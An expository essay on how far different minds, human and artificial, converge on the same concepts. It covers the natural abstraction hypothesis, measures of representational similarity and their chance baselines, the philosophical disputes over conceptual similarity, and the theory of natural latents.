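# How Far Different Minds Converge on the Same Concepts

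## What it means to say that minds share concepts

People who speak the same language do not always attach the same concepts to its words. Two friends might talk about insects for years, both calling flies, ants and beetles insects and neither using the word for a mouse. They would have no reason to suspect a difference until one of them found a spider in the bath and called it an insect, and the other objected. Many psychology undergraduates appear to believe, mistakenly, that spiders are insects, as Hampton remarks in *Varieties of Natural Concepts* (2024).

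The friends' agreement needs explaining as much as their disagreement does. Neither had a list of all the insects. Each saw a handful of examples and then sorted many unfamiliar animals in nearly the same way. Perhaps the animals fall into groups that any observer would notice, or perhaps the friends agree because they have the same kind of eyes and brain and grew up with the same picture books. If the first explanation is right, we would expect a mind with other senses and another upbringing, such as a bat or a computer program that has learned from photographs, to sort the world much as people do. If the second is right, we have less reason to expect this.

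### Concepts, words and representations

A concept is a mental category or variable that a system uses to sort things, predict and draw inferences. *Insect* is a category, while *temperature* is a variable. Someone who has the concept of temperature can rank a bath as hotter than a puddle and expect the bath to cool. Following Gottlob Frege, Hampton gives every concept two sides, the set of things that fall under it (its extension) and the properties that determine what belongs in that set. Lawyers can sometimes spell out these properties. When Hampton served on a London jury, the judge explained that a person is guilty of receiving stolen goods if they had the property, someone had stolen it earlier, and they knew it was stolen. Most everyday concepts have no such list. Ludwig Wittgenstein's example was games, which resemble one another in overlapping ways although no single definition fits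 them all.

A word is a public label for a concept, and the concept can change while the word stays the same. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted to make Pluto a "dwarf planet", which changed both the definition of "planet" in astronomy and the set of objects it covers. Concepts also exist without words. According to Hampton, some pigeons can, after long training, identify cancerous tissue in X-rays about as well as human pathologists.

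"Mind" is a loaded term for some of the things discussed here, and "cognitive system" is more neutral. A cognitive system is anything that learns a model of its surroundings and uses the model to act or predict. People, pigeons and artificial neural networks are all cognitive systems. An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the program's outputs are close to the right ones.

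Such a system has to deal with much that it cannot observe directly. A doctor who finds a fever, a cough and a sore throat in one patient explains all three by an infection. The infection is a latent variable in her reasoning, meaning a quantity that she does not observe directly but that her model uses to explain what she does observe. Many concepts work like this. We see six legs, a segmented body and often wings, and the category *insect*, which we don't observe directly, explains why these features occur together.

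A representation is the internal state a system uses to stand for a thing. When a neural network receives a photograph of a beetle, the representation is a long list of numbers, one for the activity of each unit. In a person, it is presumably some pattern of brain activity. Two systems can give the same answer even when their representations are very different.

The two friends may have different concepts or only different beliefs, and Hampton sets out both views. On the first, anyone who thinks spiders are insects has the wrong concept of spider, insect, or both. On the second, which he associates with the philosophers Jerry Fodor, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, "insect" refers to whatever class of animals the word actually names, so both friends have the concept and one of them holds a false belief about it. A practical check is to tell the mistaken friend that insects have six legs and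 spiders eight. If she says she was wrong, she meant the same category as everyone else. If she says that to her anything small with many legs is an insect, she is using the same word for a different category.

That check only works when there is an expert to defer to, and often there isn't. During arguments over the Covid-19 lockdown laws, British members of Parliament had to consider what distinguishes a "party" from a "work event", with no expert to settle the question. *Convergence of abstractions*, a short statement of research aims, gives similar cases. People share the concepts *cat* and *pain* but disagree about whether a given colour is blue or green, and about how "freedom" applies to a given situation. Sometimes one party to such a disagreement has made an error, and sometimes the two just have different goals. A theory of concepts should be able to distinguish these cases.

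### The natural abstraction hypothesis

*Convergence of abstractions* gives two of the practical reasons AI researchers took up the question. People frame their values in human concepts, so to act on those values, a machine needs concepts that match closely enough. Engineers who look inside a trained network also have to translate what they find into their own concepts. Both jobs are easier if a learner's surroundings largely determine which concepts it forms.

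The hypothesis comes from John Wentworth. When Daniel Filan interviewed him for episode *15* of AXRP (2022), a podcast about AI safety research, Wentworth was working independently on AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend). In his usage, an abstraction is a summary that keeps some of the information about a thing and discards the rest. The information worth keeping is whatever is relevant to things "far away", which can mean elsewhere in space or later in time. A mouse running from a cat needs to know the cat's position and direction, but not how each of its hairs moves, because that makes no difference the mouse could predict. Similarly, a gear in a gearbox contains an enormous number of jiggling atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do.

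Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, the information relevant far away from the system fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that minds with a wide variety of designs learn and use approximately the same summaries.

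The wording of the claim has varied in strength. In one early version, the summaries are "exactly" the concepts that people typically use. In slides for a talk, Wentworth wrote only that "most human concepts work this way". The softer version is easier to believe but harder to test, since one human concept that matches no compact summary would refute only the strict version. "A wide variety" of minds is loose in the same way, because a defender can always call a mind that fails to share a concept an exception. Wentworth has admitted that he isn't sure exactly which systems the claim covers. His working guess is systems shaped by many small local improvements, as brains were by evolution and neural networks are by training. He is more certain that the claim concerns internal structure, so two systems that make identical predictions by quite different internal means would not count as convergence.

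It is easy to run the three claims together, but each can hold where the others fail.

Even if abstractability is true, people might use summaries other than the ones the world offers. *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's yearly account of his research, gives the example of a gas in a box. After a short time, the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume contain all the information any observer, human or alien, could use to predict the gas's motion. This was already true in antiquity, yet people did not find it easy to tell heat from temperature, as Hampton notes, and children still start with naive ideas of physics that schooling has to rebuild. So a compact summary can be available for a very long time before anyone has it as a concept. Other kinds of mind may also miss it if finding it takes more examples or computation than they have.

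Human-compatibility could hold without convergence. People have similar brains, and the summaries they use might suit those brains in particular. If so, agreement between humans would be poor evidence about machines. Human-compatibility could also hold without abstractability. This would happen in a world where nearly everything depended on the fine detail of everything else, with a few exceptions, and people had concepts only for those exceptions. They would think in compact summaries even though most of the world could not be summarized that way. A reader's comment on *The Plan* suggests that the actual world is at least a little like this. Nobody can explain intuitively why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C. A detailed simulation of the molecules yields the number, but a diagram of the reasons would have too many connections to be useful. People may overestimate how much of the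 world can be summarized because they mostly discuss the parts that can be.

Convergence is the claim for which misleading evidence is easiest to find. Two neural networks may learn from the same photographs, which people took of things they found worth photographing. The networks could well end up with matching concepts because of those photographs, even if the world could be sorted in many other ways. Networks might also converge without human-compatibility, by agreeing on categories that no human has.

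The claims therefore need separate evidence, and Wentworth's original plan had a different experiment for each. To test abstractability, experimenters would simulate a physical system in detail and check whether only a small amount of information reaches its distant parts. To test human-compatibility, they would check whether a person recognises the resulting summaries. To test convergence, they would train learners in a simulated environment whose summaries they already know, then look for those summaries inside the learners. Wentworth expected that convergence would also require mathematical proofs. By the end of 2025, *The Plan* had regrouped the work into two "prongs". Territory-first research looks for properties of physical systems, such as the gas, that make a particular summary suit them, and it has little to do with any particular mind. Most of the mathematics so far belongs there,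 including natural latents, which are latent variables that meet strict conditions. Mind-first research would involve training several kinds of network on real-world data and looking for what they have in common internally. Wentworth thinks this side is much less well understood.

### One set of concepts or a common stock

Philosophers have long asked a version of this question. Plato wrote of carving nature at its joints, and the modern debate is about natural kinds, which are categories that correspond to real structure in the world and not just to human convention. Philosophers still dispute whether any exist, and which ones. The natural abstraction hypothesis is close to the view that natural kinds exist, but it also covers manufactured things. A car can be as natural an abstraction as a tree, whereas philosophers disagree over whether artefacts can be natural kinds. The hypothesis also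 claims that many different minds will learn the same abstractions, which doesn't follow from the existence of natural kinds, since most minds might never find them.

People who accept all of Wentworth's claims can still interpret them more or less strongly. In a reply to Wentworth's proposal, John Maxwell distinguished two versions. According to the unique abstraction hypothesis, there is one definite set of natural concepts, and all capable minds reach it. According to the useful abstraction hypothesis, there is a limited stock of good concepts, and different minds use different ones.

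Maxwell believes only the useful version. As he reads the unique version, it implies that each phenomenon has a single natural scientific theory, and rival schools within the sciences seem to show otherwise. He also points out that some ancient cultures had no concept of zero. Zero looks natural to anyone who has it, so people today may well lack other concepts that would look just as natural to a more capable mind. He is still optimistic about AI, because a machine that learned enough of the stock would probably have the human concepts among its own, though someone would have to identify them.

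A defender of uniqueness can answer that the rival schools haven't finished their work and that a culture without zero hadn't developed it yet. A counterexample to the unique version would need two capable minds that have ample access to the same evidence and still settle permanently on different concepts of the same things. The useful version would still hold in that case, but its weakness is the word "limited". If the stock included every category that ever helped anybody, any two minds would draw from it, however little they had in common, and the claim would be empty.

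Wentworth accepts that no mind uses all the natural concepts. People on an equatorial island who have never met snow have no concept of it, and an alien with no interest in anything on the Earth's surface would probably have no concept of trees. But he holds that the available concepts are roughly discrete, with gaps between them. A gear's speed of rotation is a natural concept, and so is its temperature. One could also define endless mixtures of the two, such as the speed squared times the cube root of the temperature, but on this view hardly any mind would use them. Similarly, a learner may lack the concept *tree*, but it won't have a slightly different concept in its place. Needs and values then affect which concepts a mind learns, but not which ones are available. Wentworth sees a sign of this in how people learn words. A listener can work out what "snow" means from a few examples, which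 would be hopeless if the word could have countless nearly identical meanings.

Concepts might drift with every small change in a learner's senses, goals or training, rather than falling into distinct options with gaps between them. Suppose a program has to store a photograph of a dog in only 100 colours and must choose the ones that best preserve the image. The best palette shifts a little if the dog is slightly different, the camera moves, or the program uses another method of choosing. Wentworth accepts that concepts drift in this way but denies that they drift far. He compares them to a scatter of points that fall into six clumps. Different sorting methods will disagree slightly about where each clump ends, and a cruder method may merge the six into two or three groups, but the methods won't produce a continuous range of arrangements in between. The two comparisons don't show whether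 *insect* or *freedom* behaves more like the palette or more like the clumps.

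## Why agreement between concepts comes in degrees, and how it is measured

The two friends who disagreed about the spider had agreed for years about flies, ants and mice, so they share the concept *insect* in part. Two minds can partly share a concept in at least four ways, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

Systems can share many concepts or only a few. A birdwatcher and her neighbour may both have *duck* and *gull*, while the birdwatcher also has concepts for two hundred other kinds of bird that the neighbour can't tell apart. The concepts they share may match closely or loosely. The neighbour's *gull* may include terns, for example, which the birdwatcher would exclude. A match may also hold for only some cases. The friends' concepts of *insect* matched perfectly for the animals they happened to meet, and a test with only flies and mice would have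 missed the difference. A match may also hold only between systems that are fairly alike. Two adults from the same town may agree about gulls when an adult and a toddler don't, and a bat may not sort birds in any way that either would recognise. Wentworth's convergence claim is mostly about how different two minds can be and still have matching concepts.

A measurement of how closely two systems' concepts agree gives no information about other pairs of systems, or about cases on which the two weren't tested.

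### Five animals on a line

Suppose two people, A and B, each place five animals on a line, putting those they consider alike close together. The positions are invented to keep the arithmetic short.

| | Chicken | Eagle | Penguin | Seal | Whale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 5.5 | 7 | 9 |

A and B differ only in where they place the penguin. A puts it near the other birds, while B, who perhaps thinks more about where animals live, puts it next to the seal. Both call the chicken, eagle and penguin birds, and neither calls the seal or the whale a bird.

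The simplest measure is agreement in extension, the share of items that both people sort the same way. For "bird" it is 100%. This measure is easy to understand, but the result depends heavily on which items are tested. If B had refused to call the penguin a bird, they would agree on 80% of these five animals, but on 99% of the items in a test that also included 95 chairs. One remedy is to count only the things that at least one of them calls a bird, so that they agree on two out of three with or without the chairs. Agreement in extension also doesn't measure how similar things are. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, point out that male college seniors and female college seniors are sets with no members in common, yet male seniors are presumably more like female seniors than like rocks.

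A researcher can measure how alike two systems' concepts are by comparing their similarity structure, meaning which things each system treats as alike and how much. Neuroscientists call the usual method representational similarity analysis. The researcher measures the distance between every pair of items within each system, then compares the two lists of distances. In *Representational Similarity Analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) used this method to test computer models against brain recordings without having to decide which unit of a model corresponds to which channel of the recording, which is hard to do.

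Five animals make ten pairs. Six of the distances are the same for A and B, and the four that involve the penguin differ. For example, the distance from chicken to penguin is 3 for A and 5.5 for B, and the distance from penguin to seal is 4 for A and 1.5 for B. The correlation between the two lists is 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 that they have no linear relation. Reversing B's line would leave its distances unchanged, and doubling its length would double them all, so neither would affect the correlation. Ignoring such differences is usually useful, but the method also loses some information. Brown and Farivar, in *The topology of representational geometry*, argue that comparing pairs of distances cannot capture the overall shape of a representational space.

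Neighbour overlap, also called mutual k-nearest neighbours, leaves out more. For each item, the researcher lists its k nearest neighbours in each system, finds the share that appears on both lists, and averages these shares over all items. With k = 1, the chicken, the eagle and the whale have the same nearest neighbour for both people, so the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. B moved only one animal, but that changed two of the lists. The penguin's nearest neighbour is the eagle for A and the seal for B, and the seal's is the whale for A and the penguin for B. With k = 2, the overlap is 0.8.

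Two systems can give an item the same neighbours and still disagree about how near they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) therefore also uses a stricter version of neighbour overlap, in which a shared neighbour counts for less the more the two systems disagree about its distance. Another of the paper's measures ignores distances, as neighbour overlap does, but covers the whole arrangement instead of small neighbourhoods. It joins all the items in each system with the shortest possible set of links and counts the links that both systems share. On a line, the shortest links run from each animal to the next. A and B have the animals in the same order, so they share all four links and score 1.

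Studies of neural networks often use another measure, centred kernel alignment. It compares two complete tables of similarities between items, so it is closer to the distance correlation than to neighbour overlap.

For concepts that are variables, conditional entropy is often more useful than distance. Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable, measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. If someone picks one of the five animals at random, the entropy of B's answer to "is it a bird?" is 0.97 bits, slightly under one because birds are in the majority. Anyone who knows A's answer also knows B's, so the conditional entropy of B's answer given A's is zero. The conditional entropy of Y given X is H(Y|X) = −Σ p(x, y) log₂ p(y|x), where the sum runs over every combination of values.

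Unlike the other measures, conditional entropy can differ depending on whose answer is used to predict the other's. Suppose A sorts the animals into land birds, seabirds and mammals. A's category then determines B's answer, but B's answer "bird" leaves open whether A would call the animal a land bird or a seabird. Averaged over the five animals, the remaining uncertainty about A's category is 0.55 bits. Conditional entropy can therefore show that one person's concept is a finer version of another's, where a single score would show only that they don't quite match. The measure ignores names. If B used "bird" for only the seal and the whale, the conditional entropy of B's answer given A's category would still be zero. It is also easily satisfied by a useless variable, since one with a different value for every animal removes all uncertainty about every other variable, though nobody would call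 it the concept *bird*. Some researchers prefer mutual information, the entropy minus the conditional entropy. Townsend (2023) considers it alongside distance-based comparison in a study of how neural networks represent things.

### What chance alone would produce

An overlap of 0.6 has to be judged against chance, because two people with nothing in common would still score above zero on average. With n items, each has n − 1 possible neighbours. If the two arrangements were unrelated, any one of A's k neighbours would be among B's k neighbours with probability k/(n − 1). *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that the average overlap is therefore also k/(n − 1). For five animals, that is 0.25 with one neighbour and 0.5 with two. Going from one neighbour to two raised A and B's score by 0.2 but raised the chance level by 0.25, so the higher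 score is not evidence of better agreement. In a test with 1,024 items and ten neighbours, the chance level is only about 0.01, so an overlap of 0.1 would be ten times the chance level.

Few measures have such a simple formula, but shuffling gives all of them a chance baseline. The researcher leaves both arrangements as they are and scrambles the pairing of items, so that A's chicken is matched with B's whale, A's eagle with B's chicken, and so on. Any agreement that remains is due to chance, so repeating the shuffle many times shows what the measure gives by chance alone.

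Gröger and colleagues set the zero point higher than the average of the shuffled scores. They take the level that only about one shuffle in twenty exceeds, call it the threshold, and calculate

(score − threshold) / (maximum − threshold),

counting anything below the threshold as zero. Perfect agreement normally still scores 1. Five animals allow only 120 pairings, few enough to check them all. An overlap of 0.6 or more occurs in 22 of them, counting the true one, and the threshold is 0.8, so A and B's calibrated overlap is zero. Perfect agreement on "bird" is hardly better evidence, because 12 of the 120 pairings produce it. Only two pairings, on the other hand, make all four of the shortest links match. With so few animals, most measures cannot distinguish a real match from a lucky one.

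| Measure | A and B | Average over all 120 pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on "bird" | 100% | 52% |
| Correlation of distances | 0.82 | 0 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 1 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Shortest links in common | 1 | 0.4 |
| Uncertainty about B's "bird", given A's | 0 bits | 0.74 bits |

Depending on the measure, A and B agree completely, at 0.82, or at 0.6, and all of these numbers are correct. If someone reports that a machine's concepts are 80% the same as ours, we can't interpret the figure without knowing the measure, and we learn little from it without also knowing the items and the chance level. The last row is easy to misread because the shuffled average is 0.74 bits, not the full 0.97. In a small sample, even an unrelated variable seems to remove some uncertainty.

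Chance correction matters a great deal for neural networks because their size alone can inflate the scores, as Gröger and colleagues found. One cause is the number of units. When a network has many units compared with the number of items, centred kernel alignment gives even unrelated representations a score well above zero, and the score rises as units are added. Neighbour overlap is mostly unaffected, since its chance level depends only on k and n. The other cause is the number of layers, the successive stages in which a network arranges its units. Researchers rarely know which layer of one network to compare with which layer of another, so they often try every pair and report the best score. Two networks of 30 layers give 900 comparisons, and the best of 900 chance scores will be well above the average one. Researchers can correct for this by repeating the whole search after each shuffle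 and comparing the real best score with the shuffled best scores, and some reported agreement between networks disappears when they do.

Shuffling also has limits. It treats the items as interchangeable, which they are not if, say, ten of them are photographs of the same dog. Gröger and colleagues note that grouped items call for restricted shuffles that keep the groups together. Also, the zero point represents no relation at all, so two systems that separate animals from vehicles and agree on nothing else would easily score above it. To find out whether they also agree about animals, one could shuffle the animals only among themselves.

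### Does similarity need something identical?

All these measures are based on the assumption that minds can have similar concepts without having any identical ones. Fodor and Lepore denied this for much of the 1990s in a dispute with the philosopher Paul Churchland.

Churchland proposed that a concept is a position or region in a space with many dimensions. A face, for example, might have a position in a space whose dimensions are features such as nose width, and faces that look alike would lie close together. *How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998) quotes a 1992 objection by Fodor and Lepore that two concepts can occupy similar positions only if they are in the same space. Two people have the same space only if its dimensions mean the same to both of them, so the proposal still depends on identical content, the notion that similarity was meant to replace.

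Their 1999 paper adds that things are always similar in some particular respect, and that it matters which one. Manufacturers make imitation diamonds as much like diamonds as they can, but a person who wants a diamond will not settle for an imitation. Explaining her behavior by her desires and beliefs seems to require that both involve the concept *diamond*, not just a similar one. Also, if one thing is like a second, and the second is like a third, the first may not be like the third. Cats are like leopards because both are felines, and leopards are like explosions because both are dangerous, but cats are not much like explosions.

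The difficulty is worst when people have different beliefs. Suppose you think of Nebraska as about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your space then has a dimension that mine lacks. How many such differences can there be before our concepts of Nebraska stop being similar? Fodor and Lepore hold that similarity between spaces with different dimensions is undefined.

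Churchland answered in 1998, in *Conceptual Similarity across Sensory and Neural Diversity*, relying on Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell's work. Their idea was to compare the distances between items, as in the five-animal example, instead of the dimensions. If the distances follow the same pattern in both spaces, it does not matter how many dimensions each space has or what those dimensions stand for.

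Laakso and Cottrell measured agreement between small neural networks that learned to name colours. The data were light measurements from 627 colour samples, which the networks had to label red, yellow, green, blue or purple. They coded the measurements in three ways, as decimals, as strings of ones and zeros, and as bumps of activity spread over five units, and compared these codes to the senses of different species. A fourth code left out the measurements and used only the sample's number in a list sorted by colour. They trained five networks on each code, then correlated the distances between colours inside one network with those inside another. Networks with the same code correlated above 0.87. Networks trained on different codes of the measurements correlated above 0.8, and the sample-number networks agreed with the others somewhat less. In further experiments, networks with different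 numbers of internal units also formed similar representations.

This is weaker evidence for convergence than it may look. The decimal and bump codes were almost perfectly correlated before any training, so training had little difference to remove. The comparison with the sample numbers is stronger evidence, because that code had almost no correlation with the rest. But all the networks learned the same five labels, and any network that succeeds has to represent reds differently from blues, so some similarity is expected. The experiment does show that differently built systems can be compared and that the comparison gives a definite answer, which is enough to contradict the claim that such similarity is undefined.

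Fodor and Lepore replied that Churchland had confused two kinds of space. In a neural space each dimension is the activity of one neuron, while in a space of meanings each dimension is a property that the thinker takes things to have. They argued that a way of matching brain states is not yet a way of matching what those states are about. In their example, my concept *rock* has a place on three dimensions, from hard to soft, from black to white and from heavy to light. Yours has the same place on those three, but you have a fourth dimension for how alive things are, and you think rocks are more alive than turtles. My space fits inside yours, but we still have very different concepts of a rock.

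The example works against the proposal they attribute to Churchland, which is to match a smaller space to part of a larger one, but not against distance correlation. Your fourth dimension moves rocks away from bricks and towards animals, so our distances differ and the score drops, if the test includes some bricks and animals. Similarly, the one extra belief in the Nebraska case changes a few distances a little, so the score changes a little. No measure supplies a cut-off below which our concepts stop being similar, but we need one only when we have a particular use in mind.

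Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, defend the same approach for language models, programs that learn from the way words occur together in text. The dimensions of such a model usually have no meaning that anyone could state, so comparing two models doesn't require their dimensions to mean the same thing. Rotating the whole space changes the coordinates but keeps all the distances the same. They say that if a word has the same hundred nearest neighbours in two models, that is a reason to think both models represent it similarly, even if the models have different numbers of dimensions.

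Fodor and Lepore are still right that things can be similar only in some respect. The experimenter chooses that respect when she picks the items and the way to measure distance. The items must also be the same on both sides. Laakso and Cottrell could pair the points in two networks because they knew which colour sample had produced each one. This requires only that the samples be the same, so it doesn't presuppose identical concepts. But the experimenter must be able to present an item without relying on anyone's concept of it, which is easy with a colour sample. With *freedom*, she can offer only descriptions of situations and has to assume that both people understand them alike, so Fodor and Lepore's problem returns, at least in part.

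The five animals also show that a pattern of distances doesn't by itself determine what the points stand for. Suppose we had A's and B's positions but no labels on B's, and had to match the animals from the distances alone. One possible matching swaps the chicken with the whale and the eagle with the seal, and leaves the penguin matched with itself. This wrong matching scores higher than the correct one on both measures, with a correlation of distances of 0.96 against 0.82 and a nearest-neighbour overlap of 0.8 against 0.6. Such accidents happen easily with five points on a line, but should be much rarer with hundreds of items in many dimensions.

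Landau and Keren (2026) make a more general argument to this effect in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. Suppose a brain or network enters a certain state when a dog is present, and also when a horse is present in bad light. The state could represent dogs and sometimes misfire, or it could represent both dogs and badly lit horses. Another system with the same pattern of distances would have the same ambiguity, so finding one wouldn't show which interpretation is right. Landau and Keren suggest looking at what the state is for and how the rest of the system uses it. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues similarly warn that representational similarity analysis can mislead researchers about the mechanisms inside the systems they compare.

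Churchland's side can therefore explain well how two differently built systems could have similar concepts, so long as both can respond to the same things. But distances alone don't explain what makes a state a concept of rocks rather than of something else. Fodor and Lepore read Churchland as using causes to explain what the dimensions stand for, so that one stands for redness because of how red things affect it. They ask why causes shouldn't then also settle that a state is about dogs, which would make positions in the space unnecessary. One possible reply is that causes determine what a concept is about, while distances determine how a particular mind thinks of it. Two people can both have a concept of penguins because of how penguins have affected them, and still disagree about whether penguins are more like eagles or seals. Neither this reply nor any measure of distance solves the diamond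 problem, since a person can treat two very similar things quite differently.

### Could two minds have nothing in common?

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that we can make no sense of two minds that understand the world equally well but share no concepts. If agreement has degrees, such a pair ought to be at the bottom of the scale.

Davidson begins from the common idea that people in other cultures or periods may have a different "conceptual scheme", a whole system of categories through which they see the world. Writers who say this usually describe the foreign scheme in their own language. Benjamin Lee Whorf, for instance, held that English and Hopi could not be calibrated with each other, but used English to convey what Hopi sentences mean. Davidson says that talk of different points of view makes sense only if there is a common system of coordinates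 on which to plot them.

Davidson then supposes that schemes go with languages, so a completely different scheme would be a language we could not translate at all. To show that a creature's noises are a language, we would have to credit it with detailed beliefs and intentions, and it is hard to see how we could do that without translating what it says. Davidson also rejects two other ways its language might qualify as a different scheme, by organising the world or by fitting experience. Only things with parts can be organised, as when a person organises a closet by arranging the clothes in it. If we can pick out the parts of the creature's world, we already share some concepts with it. And a theory that fits all possible evidence, Davidson argues, is just a true theory. A different scheme would then be largely true but untranslatable, and he thinks we have no grasp of truth in a language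 apart from translating it into one we know.

Partial differences are easier to understand because we can use the rest of the language to interpret them. Suppose a ketch sails past and your friend calls it a "yawl". Both are two-masted boats, but they differ in the position of the smaller mast. Your friend may have misjudged where the mast is. If his eyesight is good and his view is clear, he more likely uses the word "yawl" a little differently from you. You can weigh these explanations because you assume he is right about the sea, the boat and most other things. Davidson calls this policy charity and says we cannot begin to interpret people without assuming that they are mostly right. He also thinks no general principle could force us to say that a difference lies in concepts rather than beliefs. He doesn't conclude that everyone shares one conceptual scheme, because he thinks that if we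 cannot make sense of schemes being different, we cannot make sense of their being the same either.

Davidson considers the objection that small differences add up. We might be able to translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians to translate Plutonian into Saturnian, even though nobody could translate Plutonian into English. He replies that we would have to know that the Saturnians were translating, and that if what they told us made no sense, we would start to doubt our translation of Saturnian.

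The measures in this section make the objection harder to dismiss. If one system's distances correlate at 0.8 with a second system's, and the second's correlate at 0.8 with a third's, the correlation between the first and third could be as low as 0.28. With one more such step, it could be negative. An experimenter can also compare the two ends of the chain directly, without a translator in the middle. If she showed the same thousand pictures to two animals or two networks, and found that each used them successfully to predict or act but that their neighbour overlap was no better than chance, this would be evidence that they sort the pictures in unrelated ways. We already know, without translating anything, that pigeons trained to recognise cancer in X-rays have some way of sorting them.

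Davidson could answer that the experimenter still picks out the pictures with her own concepts, and learns about both systems only by relating them to things she already recognises. That seems right, and it fits with the need for paired items in Laakso and Cottrell's method, since we can describe how two systems differ only if they have something in common. But what they have in common may be only a set of numbered photographs, which doesn't imply that they share any concepts or agree about most things. Davidson's argument is also about speakers, whose beliefs we learn from their sentences, and it doesn't obviously apply to a pigeon or a network. Even for speakers, he shows at most that we could never recognise a completely alien set of concepts. Someone who thinks the world contains more than we could ever recognise can accept that and still believe such concepts might exist.

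## How structure in the world can lead minds to the same concepts

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined two Danish schools that teach English. One uses an old-fashioned grammar modelled on Latin and the other a streamlined grammar by Jespersen, but both grammars allow the same sentences. The boys end up sounding alike, so no one could tell from their speech alone which grammar each had learned.

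Whole theories can differ in the same way. Quine (1975), in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, considered theories that agree about everything anyone could observe but describe different things behind the observations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of Newton's laws, which predict the same motions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or drifting at a constant speed. Two physicists who disagreed about the drift could therefore still predict all the same measurements. In another example, one theory explains gravity by a field of force, and a rival explains the same motions by the curvature of spacetime.

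If training rewards a learner only for correct predictions, and many sets of inner variables give the same predictions, two learners might end up with different inner variables. This is a problem for the convergence claim, which is about what minds are like inside.

Philosophers disagree about how common such rivals are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of science doubt that every theory has one, since the convincing examples all come from highly mathematical physics. Kyle Stanford objects that the drifting universe is just Newton's theory plus a claim that, by that theory's own account, no evidence could support. Without that claim, the two physicists have the same theory. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin point out that new instruments can distinguish theories that no earlier experiment could.

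For small statistical models, though, it is easy to invent rivals that make the same predictions. Suppose two lamps stand in neighbouring windows. Each is on for half of all evenings, and they match on 99 evenings in 100. Alice thinks the first neighbour decides at random and the second copies her, with an occasional slip. Bob thinks the second neighbour decides and the first copies. Dora thinks a hidden timer controls both lamps and fails with each of them about one evening in 200. All three give the same probability to every combination of lamps, so they could not test their ideas by watching the lamps, but they could by unplugging one.

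### Mediation and redundancy

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) looked for conditions under which one person can translate another's inner, or latent, variables into her own. They assume that Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same surroundings. Both models cover at least two observations, X₁ and X₂, and give the same probability to every combination of their values. Each model also has one or more latent variables, and Alice's may look nothing like Bob's. Alice wants to be sure that she can work out the value of her latent from the value of Bob's, whatever latent he uses.

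The answer depends on two conditions. The first, mediation, requires a latent to account for everything that links the two observations. A latent Λ (the Greek letter lambda) mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once we know its value:

P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) · P(x₂ | λ).

Suppose someone rolls a die that may be loaded. A run of sixes makes us expect more sixes, but only because it is evidence that the die favors six. If we already knew exactly how the die was loaded, the earlier rolls would not help us predict the later ones, so the loading mediates between the rolls.

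The second condition, redundancy, requires that either observation alone be enough to work out the latent:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), for some functions f₁ and f₂.

If X₁ and X₂ are two small patches of a photograph of a bicycle, the bicycle's colour is redundant to the extent that each patch alone reveals it. The colour probably doesn't mediate between the patches, because they also share the photograph's lighting and sharpness.

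A natural latent meets both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two separate chunks of the gas, down to the motion of each molecule. We can estimate the temperature very well from either chunk, so the temperature is redundant. Molecular collisions scramble all the finer detail, so once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing about the details of one chunk from those of the other.

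The chunks have to be large enough and far enough apart. An estimate of the temperature from the speeds of only five molecules would typically be wrong by about a third. For a cube of air a thousandth of a millimetre wide, which contains some 25 million molecules, the error falls to less than 0.1%. Chunks that touch will share more than their temperature, because molecules cross between them. And in a room with a heater in one corner, no single temperature describes both ends.

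### Why a mediator determines whatever is redundant

Most of the theory follows from one theorem. If one latent mediates between X₁ and X₂, and a second latent is redundant over them, then the first latent determines the second.

To see why, suppose we know the value of the mediator. X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so anything we calculate from X₁ is independent of anything we calculate from X₂. But we can calculate the redundant latent from either one and get the same answer. If the redundant latent could still take more than one value, the answer from X₁ would tell us something about the answer from X₂, and they would not be independent. So each value of the mediator goes with exactly one value of the redundant latent.

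Let X₁ be an animal's head and X₂ its legs. A person can usually tell from either one alone whether the animal is an insect, so the concept *insect* is close to redundant. It is not a mediator, because it doesn't explain why ants' heads go with ants' legs rather than beetles' legs. But the theorem implies that any model that fully explains which heads go with which legs must contain enough information to separate insects from other animals, whatever categories it uses.

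The category *beetle or seal* is also redundant, because either the head or the legs alone will show whether an animal belongs to it. In general, any function of a redundant variable is redundant. The theorem therefore explains why information about insects should be available to many kinds of mind, but not why people have a word for insects and none for beetles and seals together.

### Translation in both directions

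Suppose Alice's latent is natural. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Bob's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂, as it should if he uses it to explain how they are related. Alice's latent is redundant in her model, and since she and Bob agree on the probabilities of the observations, it is redundant in his model too. His latent therefore determines hers. If his is also natural, hers determines his, and the two differ only in how they label the values, like Celsius and Fahrenheit.

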